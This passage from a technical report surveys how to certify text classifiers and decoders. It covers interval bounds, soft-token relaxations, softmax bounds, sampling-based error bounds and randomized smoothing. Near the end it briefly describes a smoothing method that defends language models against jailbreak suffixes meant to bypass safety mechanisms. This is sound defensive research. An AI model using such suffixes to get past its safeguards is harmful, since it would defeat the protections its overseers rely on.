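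To cover a region *Z*, a verifier could keep the same tree but give each token probability a lower and an upper bound that hold for every *z* in *Z*. Multiplying the lower bounds along a path gives a lower bound on the probability of that text. Summing these over the correct texts gives a lower bound on the probability of a correct output, and subtracting the same sum for the wrong texts from 1 gives an upper bound. The earlier tokens are still fixed at each node, so the verifier never merges "good" and "fine".

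None of these papers calculates how much the bounds widen over a region, so the figures here are this report's own. If each of 20 token probabilities is known only to within 5% of its nominal value, the probability of the sentence can be anywhere from 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.36 to 1.05<sup>20</sup> = 2.65 times its nominal value. Suppose that at the centre of *Z* the finished correct outputs again have a total probability of 0.63 and the finished wrong ones 0.10, but every sentence has 20 tokens. The bounds then widen from 0.63 and 0.90 to 0.23 and 0.96. With two tokens per sentence, they would widen only to 0.57 and 0.91.

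Even 5% per token is hard to achieve. If no logit moves by more than η, softmax can change a token's probability by a factor of at most *e*<sup>2η</sup>, so keeping the change within 5% requires an η of at most about 0.024. In the earlier decoder with a single latent number between 0.4 and 0.6, the logits move by up to 0.1 from their central values, so the verifier would have to split that range into five pieces. Splitting each side of a 32-dimensional box into five gives about 10<sup>22</sup> pieces. Rounding differences like those in TinyLlama, about 0.026, can exceed the limit on their own. To bound the probability of a whole 20-token sentence to within 5%, the verifier would need to bound each token's probability to within about 0.25%.

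Requiring probabilities to add up to 1 recovers some of the lost precision. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines an interval Markov chain, in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound and the true probabilities can be any values within those bounds that add up to 1. In the film review, the 5% bounds alone give "good" a minimum of 0.665. Because "fine" is at most 0.21 and "poor" at most 0.105, "good" must be at least 0.685. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) describes how to tighten every interval in such a chain. Applying this constraint at both steps of the example gives bounds of 0.61 and 0.905 for the region, close to the original 0.63 and 0.90.

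The improvement is largest for tokens that the decoder is nearly certain to choose. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.9 at each of 20 steps, and the verifier bounds the probabilities of the other tokens to within 5%. Those probabilities sum to between 0.095 and 0.105, so the most likely token has a probability between 0.895 and 0.905. The probability of the whole sentence then stays between 0.89 and 1.12 times its nominal value. Sentences made of unlikely tokens keep the wide range, and the classifier's rare errors may well be among these sentences.

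An interval Markov chain still loses the shared dependence on *z*, because the probabilities at different nodes can come from different parts of *Z*. Splitting *Z* into pieces reduces this effect, but the verifier must then repeat its calculation for each piece. On the code task, BEAVER expanded an average of about 1,140 nodes per prompt and ran the model once for each. For a region, the verifier would have to bound the decoder's logits at every such node.

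## Replacing discrete tokens with continuous mixtures

Most of the difficulty in certifying text arises because the decoder selects a single token at each step. If it instead passed on a weighted average of several tokens, its output would change gradually with *z*, and ordinary bound propagation could run from the latent region through to the classifier. But real sentences come from the original decoder, so a proof about the softened one may not hold for them.

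### Softening the choice of a token

Softmax with temperature τ turns the logits ℓ into positive weights that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ).

The decoder then feeds back the soft token Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the weight of token *i* and *e*ᵢ is its embedding. The classifier receives the same weights applied to its own embeddings. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights at temperature 1 are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 0.1, the top token has a weight of 0.99995, so the soft token almost coincides with a real one.

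Some language models can run this way without retraining. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, feed soft tokens back while a model reasons towards an answer. With QwQ-32B, they report an average accuracy of 86.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 83.8% for ordinary sampling. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested the same model on a partly different set of benchmarks and found the reverse, 80.1% with soft tokens and 82.4% with sampling. In both studies the model still writes its answer in ordinary tokens, so the input to a classifier that reads the answer still has the usual jumps. Both also mix only the most likely tokens, which adds the same jumps as top-*k* sampling. To avoid all jumps, a decoder has to mix a fixed list of tokens, such as the whole vocabulary.

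Gumbel-softmax softens sampling in the same way. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, introduced it independently. It adds Gumbel noise *U*ᵢ to each logit, as the Gumbel-max identity does, but then applies softmax instead of argmax:

*y*ᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + *U*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + *U*ⱼ)/τ).

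In the film review at *z* = 0.5, the earlier noise values of 1.1, −0.2 and 0.4 give weights of 0.573 for "good", 0.156 for "fine" and 0.271 for "poor" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the weight for "good" rises to 0.9994. At any temperature, replacing the mixture with its highest-weight token is equivalent to ordinary sampling.

The straight-through method uses the discrete token when the model runs and the soft weights only to compute gradients. At temperature τ, the derivative of the weight *p*ᵢ with respect to the logit ℓⱼ is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/τ when *i* = *j*, and −*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ/τ otherwise. Training uses these values in place of the derivative of argmax, which is zero away from ties.

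Without "poor", the film review example has two candidate words, "good" with logit *z* and "fine" with logit 1 − *z*, for *z* between 0.4 and 0.6. The decoder writes "fine" until *z* reaches 0.5, but even below that point the straight-through gradient at temperature 1 treats the weight of "good" as rising by about 0.5 per unit of *z*. The gradient is useful for choosing which way to move *z*, but it doesn't bound how the output changes, so a verifier given such a model still has to analyse argmax.

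### Attacks and training need no guarantee

An attack can use a crude relaxation because the attacker can check any counterexample by running the real model. Wang and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax to search for inputs that make a translation model produce too much text, then sampled discrete tokens from the result. For their proofs about captions, they used the exact integer program instead.

Training on mixtures has a similar safeguard, since developers can test the finished model with real tokens. Jang and colleagues trained on mixtures and evaluated on discrete choices. Their model of handwritten digits, which had categorical latent variables, reached a test loss of 101.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 107.8 with its straight-through version (lower is better). *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to soft tokens so that reinforcement learning can train a model on them. *Soft Token Alignment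 for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) uses soft tokens as a training signal to align reasoning across languages.

A model trained on mixtures can still get worse when its choices become discrete. Maddison and colleagues call this loss an integrality gap, and it arises when the network learns to transmit information through the exact proportions of a mixture, which rounding destroys. They prove that with *n* options and a temperature of at most 1/(*n* − 1), the distribution of mixtures has no peak away from the pure tokens. They describe this limit as a conservative guideline; for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is about 0.00002.

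### Why low temperatures loosen the bounds

Softmax is extremely steep at a temperature as low as 0.00002. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax's Lipschitz constant at temperature τ is exactly 1/(2τ), which is 0.5 at temperature 1 and about 25,000 at temperature 0.00002. The weights change fastest where two tokens are nearly tied and share almost all the weight, and they may hardly change elsewhere.

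The table shows the effect on the two-word film review. The last column gives the widest piece of *Z*, centred on the tie at *z* = 0.5, over which the weight of "good" varies by no more than 0.1.

| Temperature | Lipschitz constant of softmax | Weight of "good" over all of *Z* | Widest piece at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 50 | almost 0 to almost 1 | 0.002 |

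At temperature 1 the bounds are tight, but they apply to mixtures that no real decoder outputs. At temperature 0.01 the softened decoder closely matches the real one except near the tie, and its soft tokens cover almost the entire line between "good" and "fine". The bounds are then barely tighter than those from the convex hull of the two words, unless the verifier splits *Z* into very small pieces around the tie.

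### A proof for mixtures and a proof for the hull

A certificate for the softened decoder does not by itself prove anything about the real one. Suppose a classifier returns the correct label when 0.5 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂| is positive. At temperature 1, the weights on "good" and "fine" in the film review never differ by more than 0.1, so the score is at least 0.4 for every soft token and the proof succeeds. But the discrete tokens "good" and "fine" both score −0.5, so the classifier is wrong on every word the real decoder can produce.

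Feeding the mixture back into the decoder can also change which words follow. In the two-step example, "until" had a logit of 0.6, while the logits of "fun" and "overall" equalled the two coordinates of the first word's embedding. In the softened decoder at temperature 1, those coordinates never exceed 0.55, so "until" has the highest logit at every *z*, although the real decoder never outputs it.

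A classifier can also be right on every real word but fail on a mixture. The earlier classifier with the score |*x*₁ − *x*₂| − 0.5 is right on both words, but at *z* = 0.5 the softened decoder outputs their midpoint, where the classifier fails. Lowering the temperature τ shrinks the failing interval, which extends about 0.55τ to either side of the tie, but can't eliminate it, because tied tokens have equal weights at every temperature.

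A certificate over the convex hull of all candidate tokens covers the real decoder, since the hull contains each token and every mixture of them. For a longer sentence, the verifier has to carry the whole hull from step to step. To also cover the softened decoder, the hull must include every token with a positive weight. Plain softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive weight, so it is better to restrict the softened decoder to the candidates.

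As before, a proof over the hull can fail because of points that neither decoder produces. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) also warns that language models interpret some points in the hull less well than others.

Wu and colleagues compared a softened language model with its greedy counterpart over nearly a million reasoning steps. The next-token probabilities after a soft token were usually almost the same as those after its highest-weighted token alone, but the small differences accumulated, and the text gradually moved away from the greedy text. A certificate would need a bound on those differences that holds at every *z*.

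### The condition for carrying a proof over

Suppose a verifier has proved that at every step of the softened decoder, the winning logit leads all the others by at least *m*. With a vocabulary of *K* tokens, the winner's weight is then at least 1 − (*K* − 1)exp(−*m*/τ), a bound that Agarwal and colleagues use in one of their proofs. If no two token embeddings are more than *D* apart, the soft token is within

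*r* = *D*(*K* − 1)exp(−*m*/τ)

of the winner's embedding. For 50,000 tokens, a lead of 2 and a temperature of 0.1, the other tokens share a weight of at most about 0.0001. At temperature 1 the same formula gives a limit far above 1, which is useless.

The remaining error can affect both the next decoding step and the classifier. If it changes any logit in that step by at most η, the proved lead must exceed 2η to guarantee that the real decoder chooses the same token. If moving one input token by a distance *d* changes the classifier's margin by at most *Ld*, the real margin is positive when the softened margin exceeds *L* times the sum of the errors *r* over all positions.

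When these conditions hold, the certificate carries over to the real decoder, but it is no longer needed. A segment, box or ball is connected, and the logits change continuously with *z* as long as the earlier tokens stay the same. The top token could therefore change within *Z* only if two logits tied for the highest value somewhere, and the proved lead rules that out. The real decoder thus produces the same sentence for every *z* in *Z*, so running the classifier once on that sentence completes the proof.

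If two tokens tie for the top score at some point in *Z*, the condition fails there at every temperature. Softening can help find these ties and likely counterexamples, but the verifier still has to branch by token or use the hull.

### Bounds on softmax

Certifying a system that actually feeds back soft tokens requires bounds on the mixtures. Certifying a transformer requires similar bounds even when its output is discrete, because its attention layers use softmax to average vectors. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

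The simplest bounds are constants. If ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ lies between *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ for every other token *j*, then

1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(*b*ⱼ/τ)) ≤ *p*ᵢ ≤ 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ/τ)).

The weights in the temperature table come from this formula. Bounds that are linear in the logits can keep some of the shared dependence on *z*. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, explain how earlier transformer verifiers built them:

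1. Bound each exponential from above by the straight line between its end points, and from below by a tangent.
2. Add these lines to get linear bounds on the denominator.
3. Bound the reciprocal of the denominator by a line and a tangent in the same way.
4. Substitute one set of bounds into the other.

Each replacement adds slack, so Wei and colleagues combine the curves first and take a single tangent at the end. Their tightest bounds mostly start from the logarithm of the softmax weight. In the two-word review at temperature 0.1, the true weight of "good" at the tie is 0.5. The constant bounds put it between 0.119 and 0.881, the older linear bounds between 0.206 and 0.912, and the bounds based on the logarithm between 0.324 and 0.665. The older linear upper bound is looser at that point than the constant one, so a verifier should compute both and keep the tighter one.

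One version of the new bounds raised the share of certified images from 30.0% to 71.6% on a medium-sized attention network for handwritten digits, when each pixel could change by 5/256. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, where the changes were made to the sentence embedding, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points.

Another improvement is to bound the quantity the verifier needs instead of each weight separately. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact minimum of a weighted sum Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ when each logit can vary independently within an interval. The method sorts the tokens by *c*ᵢ, then gives those with the smallest coefficients their highest logits and the rest their lowest. Only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown, so *K* tokens require *K* + 1 calculations instead of 2<sup>*K*</sup>.

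Suppose the coefficients are 1, 0.5 and −1, the temperature is 1, and the logits lie within 0.1 of 2, 1 and 0. The four possible cuts give 0.698, 0.664, 0.656 and 0.698, so the minimum is 0.656. Bounding each weight separately gives a looser lower bound of 0.616.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi designed the method for attention. On a small network that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart, it raised the share of images certified from 20.3% to 77.8% for pixel changes of up to 0.03. It should also work for soft tokens. If *c*ᵢ is the value that a unit in the classifier's first layer computes from the embedding of token *i*, the method bounds that unit directly. The embeddings are fixed, so the verifier needs to sort the vocabulary only once per unit.

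Any tighter bound has to use information that the separate logit intervals leave out, such as the fact that the logits all depend on the same *z*.

### Writing several tokens from one vector

Removing the feedback while keeping the tokens discrete also simplifies the proof. A non-autoregressive decoder computes the logits for every position directly from *z*, so an uncertain token cannot affect the logits at another position. This can produce implausible sentences, as the decoder without previous words in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* showed. The words at different positions may each be likely but fit together badly.

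Recent models use this kind of decoding for a few tokens at a time. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CALM, which compresses each chunk of four tokens into one vector. A small feed-forward decoder turns the vector into four sets of logits and applies argmax to each. The decoder recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens. If errors were independent, 20 tokens decoded at 99.9% accuracy would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one error.

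Good reconstruction doesn't imply that nearby vectors have similar meanings. An early version recovered more than 99.9% of tokens with only 10 dimensions, but a slight change to the vector could produce completely unrelated tokens. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a 128-dimensional version with random noise added to the vectors. It still recovers more than 99.9% of tokens when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each coordinate, which typically moves a vector by about 3.4. This makes the decoder a promising target for verification, but testing random directions does not prove that every vector within that distance gives the same four tokens.

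A verifier attempting such a proof would bound all four sets of logits in one pass. If the bounds leave only one possible token at each position, the chunk is fixed. If they leave three at each position, there are up to 81 chunks to check.

For texts longer than four tokens, CALM decodes each vector and feeds its four tokens into the next step, because performance dropped noticeably when Shao and colleagues fed in the vectors directly. A text of 20 tokens takes five steps instead of 20, but with three candidates at each position, the worst case is still 3<sup>20</sup> texts. CALM also has no single latent vector for the whole sentence, so a region around one vector covers only four tokens.

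CALM samples by feeding random noise into the network that predicts the next vector. Each noise value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so every possible noise vector lies in a box. Unlike softmax sampling, bounded noise does not automatically make every string possible, so a claim about every possible output can still be meaningful. A verifier would have to bound the network's output over the entire box, and the box may be too large for the bound to be useful.

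*Projected Autoregression* (2026) postpones the discrete step further. Its model predicts a vector for each token and keeps revising the most recent vectors before projecting each one onto the set of token embeddings. This projection is an argmax over linear scores, like Eshra and colleagues' nearest-token rule, so a verifier can handle it with the same candidate lists.

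## Statistical guarantees from sampled outputs and random noise

Statistical methods run the decoder only at individual latent vectors, so they avoid the trouble that argmax causes for a verifier that has to bound the decoder's output over a whole region. Each run produces one sentence, regardless of what a neighbouring vector would produce. These methods work with any decoder and any classifier, including LSTMs and networks far too large for bound propagation, but their guarantees come with a confidence level, such as 95%, instead of certainty.

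### Counting errors among random draws

The simplest procedure bounds how often the classifier is wrong on sentences from *Z*:

1. Choose a probability distribution on *Z*, such as the uniform distribution on a box, and a number of draws *n*.
2. Draw *n* latent vectors independently and decode each one.
3. Run the classifier on each sentence and count the errors, *k*.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate from *n* and *k*.

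The usual bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934. If the true error rate is *p*, the number of errors in *n* independent draws follows a binomial distribution. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with a probability of exactly 5%. With no errors, this condition is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Draws | Bound with no errors | Bound with 1 error | Bound with 5 errors |
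|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.105% |

The 95% confidence level means that if a team repeated the whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true error rate in at most 5% of the repeats. The team has to fix *n* in advance, because drawing until the bound looks good would make it too low more often than that. Testing many regions also raises the chance of a wrong bound. With 20 regions at 95% confidence each, one wrong bound would be unsurprising. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the team can use 99.75% for each, which raises the bound for 1,000 error-free draws from 0.30% to 0.60%.

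If people label the decoded sentences, the count in step 3 doesn't have to assume that every sentence from *Z* deserves the label *y*.

If the decoder samples its tokens, each run also includes its random choices. Repeated runs at a single latent vector bound the error probability there, and about 3,000 runs without an error put that probability below 0.1%. BEAVER's bounds hold with certainty, but on two of its three tasks they were far too wide to prove an error rate that low. If the team draws a new *z* for each run, the bound applies only to the average error probability over *Z*.

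### Rare failures and chosen inputs

In the one-word film reviews, suppose retraining raises the logit of "poor" from 0.45 to 0.50001, and the classifier is wrong on "poor". The decoder now outputs "poor" when *z* is between 0.49999 and 0.50001, which is 0.01% of the region from 0.4 to 0.6. A test with 1,000 uniform draws has a 90% chance of missing this interval. Its bound of 0.30% is still correct, because the true error rate is 0.01%. But an adversary who can choose *z* will set it to 0.5 and get an error every time.

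The bound also holds only for the distribution that the team sampled. If users' latent vectors follow another distribution, whose density is nowhere more than *c* times the sampled density, their error rate is at most *c* times the bound. For users whose *z* is uniform between 0.49 and 0.51, *c* is 10, so a bound of 0.30% becomes 3%. This correction is useless in many dimensions, because a density 1.5 times as high in each of 32 independent coordinates is about 430,000 times as high overall.

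GenProve's guaranteed fractions also depend on the choice of distribution, although they need no confidence level. A team that wants to know the error rate for its users can collect 1,000 of their messages, label them and apply the same formula. This needs no decoder, and the result holds for future messages from the same source.

### A majority vote under latent noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every latent vector within some distance of a centre, so it also covers an adversary who picks *z* inside that ball. It replaces the classifier *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*. To label a latent vector *z*, *g* adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, decodes the result and runs *f* on the output. It returns the label that *f* gives with the highest probability over the noise.

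Let *p* be the probability of that label at the centre. If *p* is above one half, *g* returns the same label at every latent vector within the radius

*R* = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived this guarantee for classifiers with noise on their input, and here the "classifier" is the composed network *f*(*G*(*z*)).

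The bound comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels. Moving the centre by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy points with it. The share of points with the top label falls fastest when those points all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the centre moves straight towards the other side. In that case the share drops from *p* to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, the share is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and reaches one half at 0.64. The argument does not require *G* to be continuous.

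The film reviews are a worst case because the decoder switches only once, from "fine" to "good" at *z* = 0.5. If the classifier gives the two words different labels, then at *z* = 0.58 with σ = 0.1, the noisy value stays above 0.5 with probability Φ(0.8) = 0.788. The radius is therefore 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.08, which is exactly the distance from *z* to the switch.

The exact value of *p* is unknown, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a first batch of perhaps 100 draws to pick the likely top label. It then uses a second, larger batch to compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that label's probability, and this bound replaces *p* in the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. When 9,000 of 10,000 draws agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.61. Even if all 10,000 draws agree, the radius cannot exceed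 3.2σ, and using 100,000 draws raises this limit only to 3.8σ.

The certificate applies to the vote *g*, not to a single run of *f*. A deployed system therefore has to encode each message, then repeatedly add noise, decode and classify, and count the labels. With a limited number of draws, it may abstain or return the wrong winner, especially near the edge of the ball, where the vote is close.

In return, the certificate covers the user's own text. If the code *E*(*x*) of a message *x* lies within *R* of the centre, the vote on that message has the certified label, even if the decoder would never write *x*. The certificate does not cover texts whose codes fall outside this ball. It shows only that the label matches the one at the centre, so whether the label is correct depends on whether the texts in the ball share a meaning.

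The noise is much larger than the certified radius. In *d* dimensions its typical length is σ√*d*, which is about 14 for 768 dimensions and σ = 0.5, more than 20 times the radius of 0.64. The vote therefore depends on how the decoder behaves far outside the certified ball.

### From altered pictures to written answers

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used this kind of vote with an image generator. Their generator takes a picture and a latent vector and returns an altered picture, for example one with fog or blur. They trained it on pairs of clean and altered CIFAR10 photographs covering 12 kinds of alteration. To certify a classifier, they added Gaussian noise to the latent vector, ran the generator and the classifier 10,000 times per picture, and applied the formula at 99.9% confidence.

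Half of the altered pictures had latent codes no longer than 3.9. Wong and Kolter certified the correct label out to that distance for 15.3% of test pictures with σ = 1.22 and for 39.4% with σ = 3.19. A radius of 3.9 includes most cases of defocus blur and JPEG compression, so the certificate has some practical meaning. But the extra noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.7% on clean pictures, and from 83.9% to 65.0% on kinds of alteration absent from training.

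They also tried a radius of 10.2, which would have covered three quarters of the codes. With σ = 3.19, this radius is just within the limit for 10,000 draws, but they certified no pictures. They explain that the noise vectors, with a typical length of about 23, come close to the edge of the region that the generator learned, which has a radius of 28. The vectors are probably longer than that. Noise in the roughly 500 latent dimensions that they list would have a typical length of about 23 with σ = 1, but about 70 with σ = 3.19, which is far outside the region.

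These certificates are also hard to use in a deployed system. They compare votes that all start from the same clean picture, with different latent vectors, but a deployed classifier receives only the altered picture. A text autoencoder avoids this problem because its encoder turns each incoming message into a latent vector.

A brief search in December 2026 found no work that certifies a text classifier by running this vote through a text decoder, but was too limited to show that none exists. The noise search in *Label Forensics* comes close. If its noise were Gaussian and its threshold of 0.7 were a lower confidence bound, the formula would certify a vote within a radius of 0.52σ.

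In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend smoothing to models that generate sequences. They pass the model's final response to a classifier, called an oracle, and count the labels it assigns. The oracle might sort responses into harmful and harmless, translate them into robot commands, or group answers that mean the same thing. Their theory requires a bound on the oracle's error rate, so it takes the oracle's reliability as given, as BEAVER's toxicity experiment did with its classifier.

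They also relate the number of samples to the radius and find that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number suffices with minimal loss. As a rough guide from the limits above, 100 unanimous draws can certify a radius of up to 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence, almost half of what 10,000 draws can certify. That could be a worthwhile trade-off when every draw requires running a decoder.

### Sentences with neighbouring codes

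A latent ball is a useful specification only if sentences with nearby codes have similar meanings, which ordinary training does not ensure. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020) trained an adversarial autoencoder on Yelp reviews. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct sentences while a second network pushes their codes towards a Gaussian distribution. For a sentence praising a waitress called Katie, one of the five nearest neighbours in latent space was "the crab po boy was also bland and forgettable".

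Shen and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the encoder and decoder are powerful enough, every one-to-one assignment of codes to training sentences allows an equally good reconstruction score. The training objective therefore does not favor placing similar sentences together. They also showed this on 500 artificial sequences of zeros and ones that formed five clusters. The autoencoder reconstructed every sequence perfectly but mixed the clusters in its latent space.

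To fix this, they delete random words from each sentence and train the autoencoder to restore the original. Two sentences with many words in common can then produce similar damaged versions, so giving them nearby codes helps the model. With this change, all five neighbours of the sentence about Katie praised staff.

To measure the improvement, Shen and colleagues took each sentence's ten nearest neighbours by edit distance, the number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sentence into another, and checked how many were also neighbours in latent space. The share was 1.5 to 2 times as high with the deletions as without them. It was below 1% for the adversarially regularized autoencoder, the generator that Yuan and colleagues cite when they suggest extending GCert to text. But edit distance measures shared wording, so a high share doesn't prove that neighbours agree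 in meaning.

Even a well-organised latent space contains places where the label changes. Shen and colleagues computed a "sentiment vector" from 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and subtracted it from the code of a sentence about loving the food. The decoded sentence still expressed love for the food but ended with "will never come back again". A ball large enough to include that step would contain sentences whose correct labels differ.

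SONAR, the larger autoencoder that Zinkovich and colleagues use, is better but still imperfect. In their test on 790 image queries, its reconstructions scored 0.72 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which an exact copy scores 1, while two other autoencoders scored 0.22 and 0.02. Paraphrases of the same query formed clusters about as distinct as those of CLIP, an encoder known for a well-organised embedding space, but the clusters were less distinct for longer sentences.

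One of SONAR's 768 coordinates correlates strongly with text length (−0.956), so paraphrases of different lengths may lie further apart than their meanings would suggest. Adding noise of equal size to every coordinate could also change the length of the decoded sentence as well as its content.

Poor neighbourhoods affect the vote in two ways. If noisy codes decode to unrelated sentences, the labels split and the procedure returns a small radius or abstains, which wastes computation but is not misleading. It is worse if a sentence with a different meaning has a code inside the certified ball, because *g* is then guaranteed to misclassify it by giving it the centre's label.

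A team can measure the coverage before relying on a radius *R*. It collects paraphrases that people wrote independently, encodes them and counts how many codes fall inside the ball of radius *R*. If 180 of 200 do, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of such paraphrases inside the ball is about 86% at 95% confidence. A similar test with sentences of other meanings measures how often the ball contains texts it should exclude.

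### Noise on words and embeddings

Adding noise to the text itself removes the need for an autoencoder. The certificate then covers every text within a certain number of edits of the input, or within a certain distance of it in embedding space, instead of a region of latent vectors.

*CERT-ED* (2024) takes a vote over copies of the text in which each token is deleted independently with probability *q*. If an attacker inserts, removes or replaces *r* tokens, the deletions remove every difference between the original and altered texts with probability *q*<sup>*r*</sup>, and the classifier then gets the same input in both cases. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most 1 − *q*<sup>*r*</sup>. For *q* = 0.9 and three edits, this is 0.271, so a label with a probability above 0.771 keeps its majority.

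This approach suits long documents better than short ones. If the question "Are you a robot?" has five tokens, including the question mark, a deletion rate of 90% removes all of them 59% of the time, and the classifier can't reach a meaningful majority on empty inputs.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each of four attacks. Against synonym substitution, it randomly replaces words with synonyms, favouring the closest ones. Against reordering, it shuffles the words, and against deletion, it shuffles them and blanks some out. Against insertion, it shuffles the words and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, which gives the same radius formula as in latent space.

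A radius in embedding space has to be translated back into words. In the film reviews, replacing "good" with "fine" moves the input by 1.41. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee covers that replacement only if the top label has a probability of at least 99.8%. With σ = 1, 92.1% is enough, but stronger noise makes the text harder to classify. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with σ = 1.5, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. Accuracy rose to 84% when they started from a version that had already learned to handle slight noise.

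The Text-CRS paper tests two models on three datasets, using 100,000 noisy copies of each text and 99.9% confidence. With the best noise level for each combination of attack, model and dataset, the method certified the correct label for an average of 90.2% of texts, while the ordinary models had an average accuracy of 91.2%. The 90.2% includes texts certified at any radius, however small, and the share falls as the required radius grows. The paper also reports that Text-CRS beat two earlier methods on synonym substitution in every setting, but its own results include exceptions. With BERT and the strongest noise on film reviews, for example, Text-CRS certified 78.8% of texts and the earlier method CISS certified 84.0%.

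More recent methods apply such votes to large language models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies ChatGPT-3.5 as a classifier using only its API. A language model first reduces a text to its most informative words. The method then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, keeps the copies in the largest cluster of similar meanings, and counts their labels. The average certified radius was 1.58 changed words for short film reviews and 3.51 for news articles. An earlier method that masks words and leaves them blank reached 1.24 and 2.78.

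These radii rest on an approximation. Suppose each copy leaves *s* of the text's *n* words unchanged, and the attacker changes *d* words. The chance that at least one of the attacker's words is among the *s* is

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*)/C(*n*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. The probability of a label can then change by at most γΔ, where γ is the largest chance that the prediction changes when such a word is present. Without further knowledge, only γ = 1 is safe. Wang and colleagues instead set γ to the top label's own probability, which they justify with an independence assumption.

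With ten words, three of them unchanged, and one word altered by the attacker, Δ is 0.3. If the top label has a probability of 0.75, the certificate fails under the safe bound (0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45) but passes under the approximation (0.75 − 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.525).

The proof also assumes that the replacement words depend only on the words left in place. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker who changes that word can change the synonym too. The bound applies to votes from all the copies, but the procedure counts only those in the largest cluster, which may be a different cluster for an altered text. The reported radii are therefore better treated as estimates than as certificates.

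A guarantee that only counts changed words can also cover changes that reverse the meaning. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) and CluCERT's stated guarantee both allow any word at the changed positions. A radius of one word around "The film was good" would then include "The film was poor", so a valid certificate would prove that the classifier mislabels the second sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that radii are small for film reviews because a review's sentiment depends on a few emotional words. A good classifier should have a small radius in such cases.

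*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) accounts for both how many tokens change and how far each one moves in embedding space. Its method samples random subsets of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety mechanisms. It covers any suffix an attacker might add by treating the suffix as a replacement for dummy tokens in a text of fixed length.

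For a text classifier, the finer measure could exclude some replacements that change the meaning, but not all. Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so the embeddings of "good" and "poor" may be close together.
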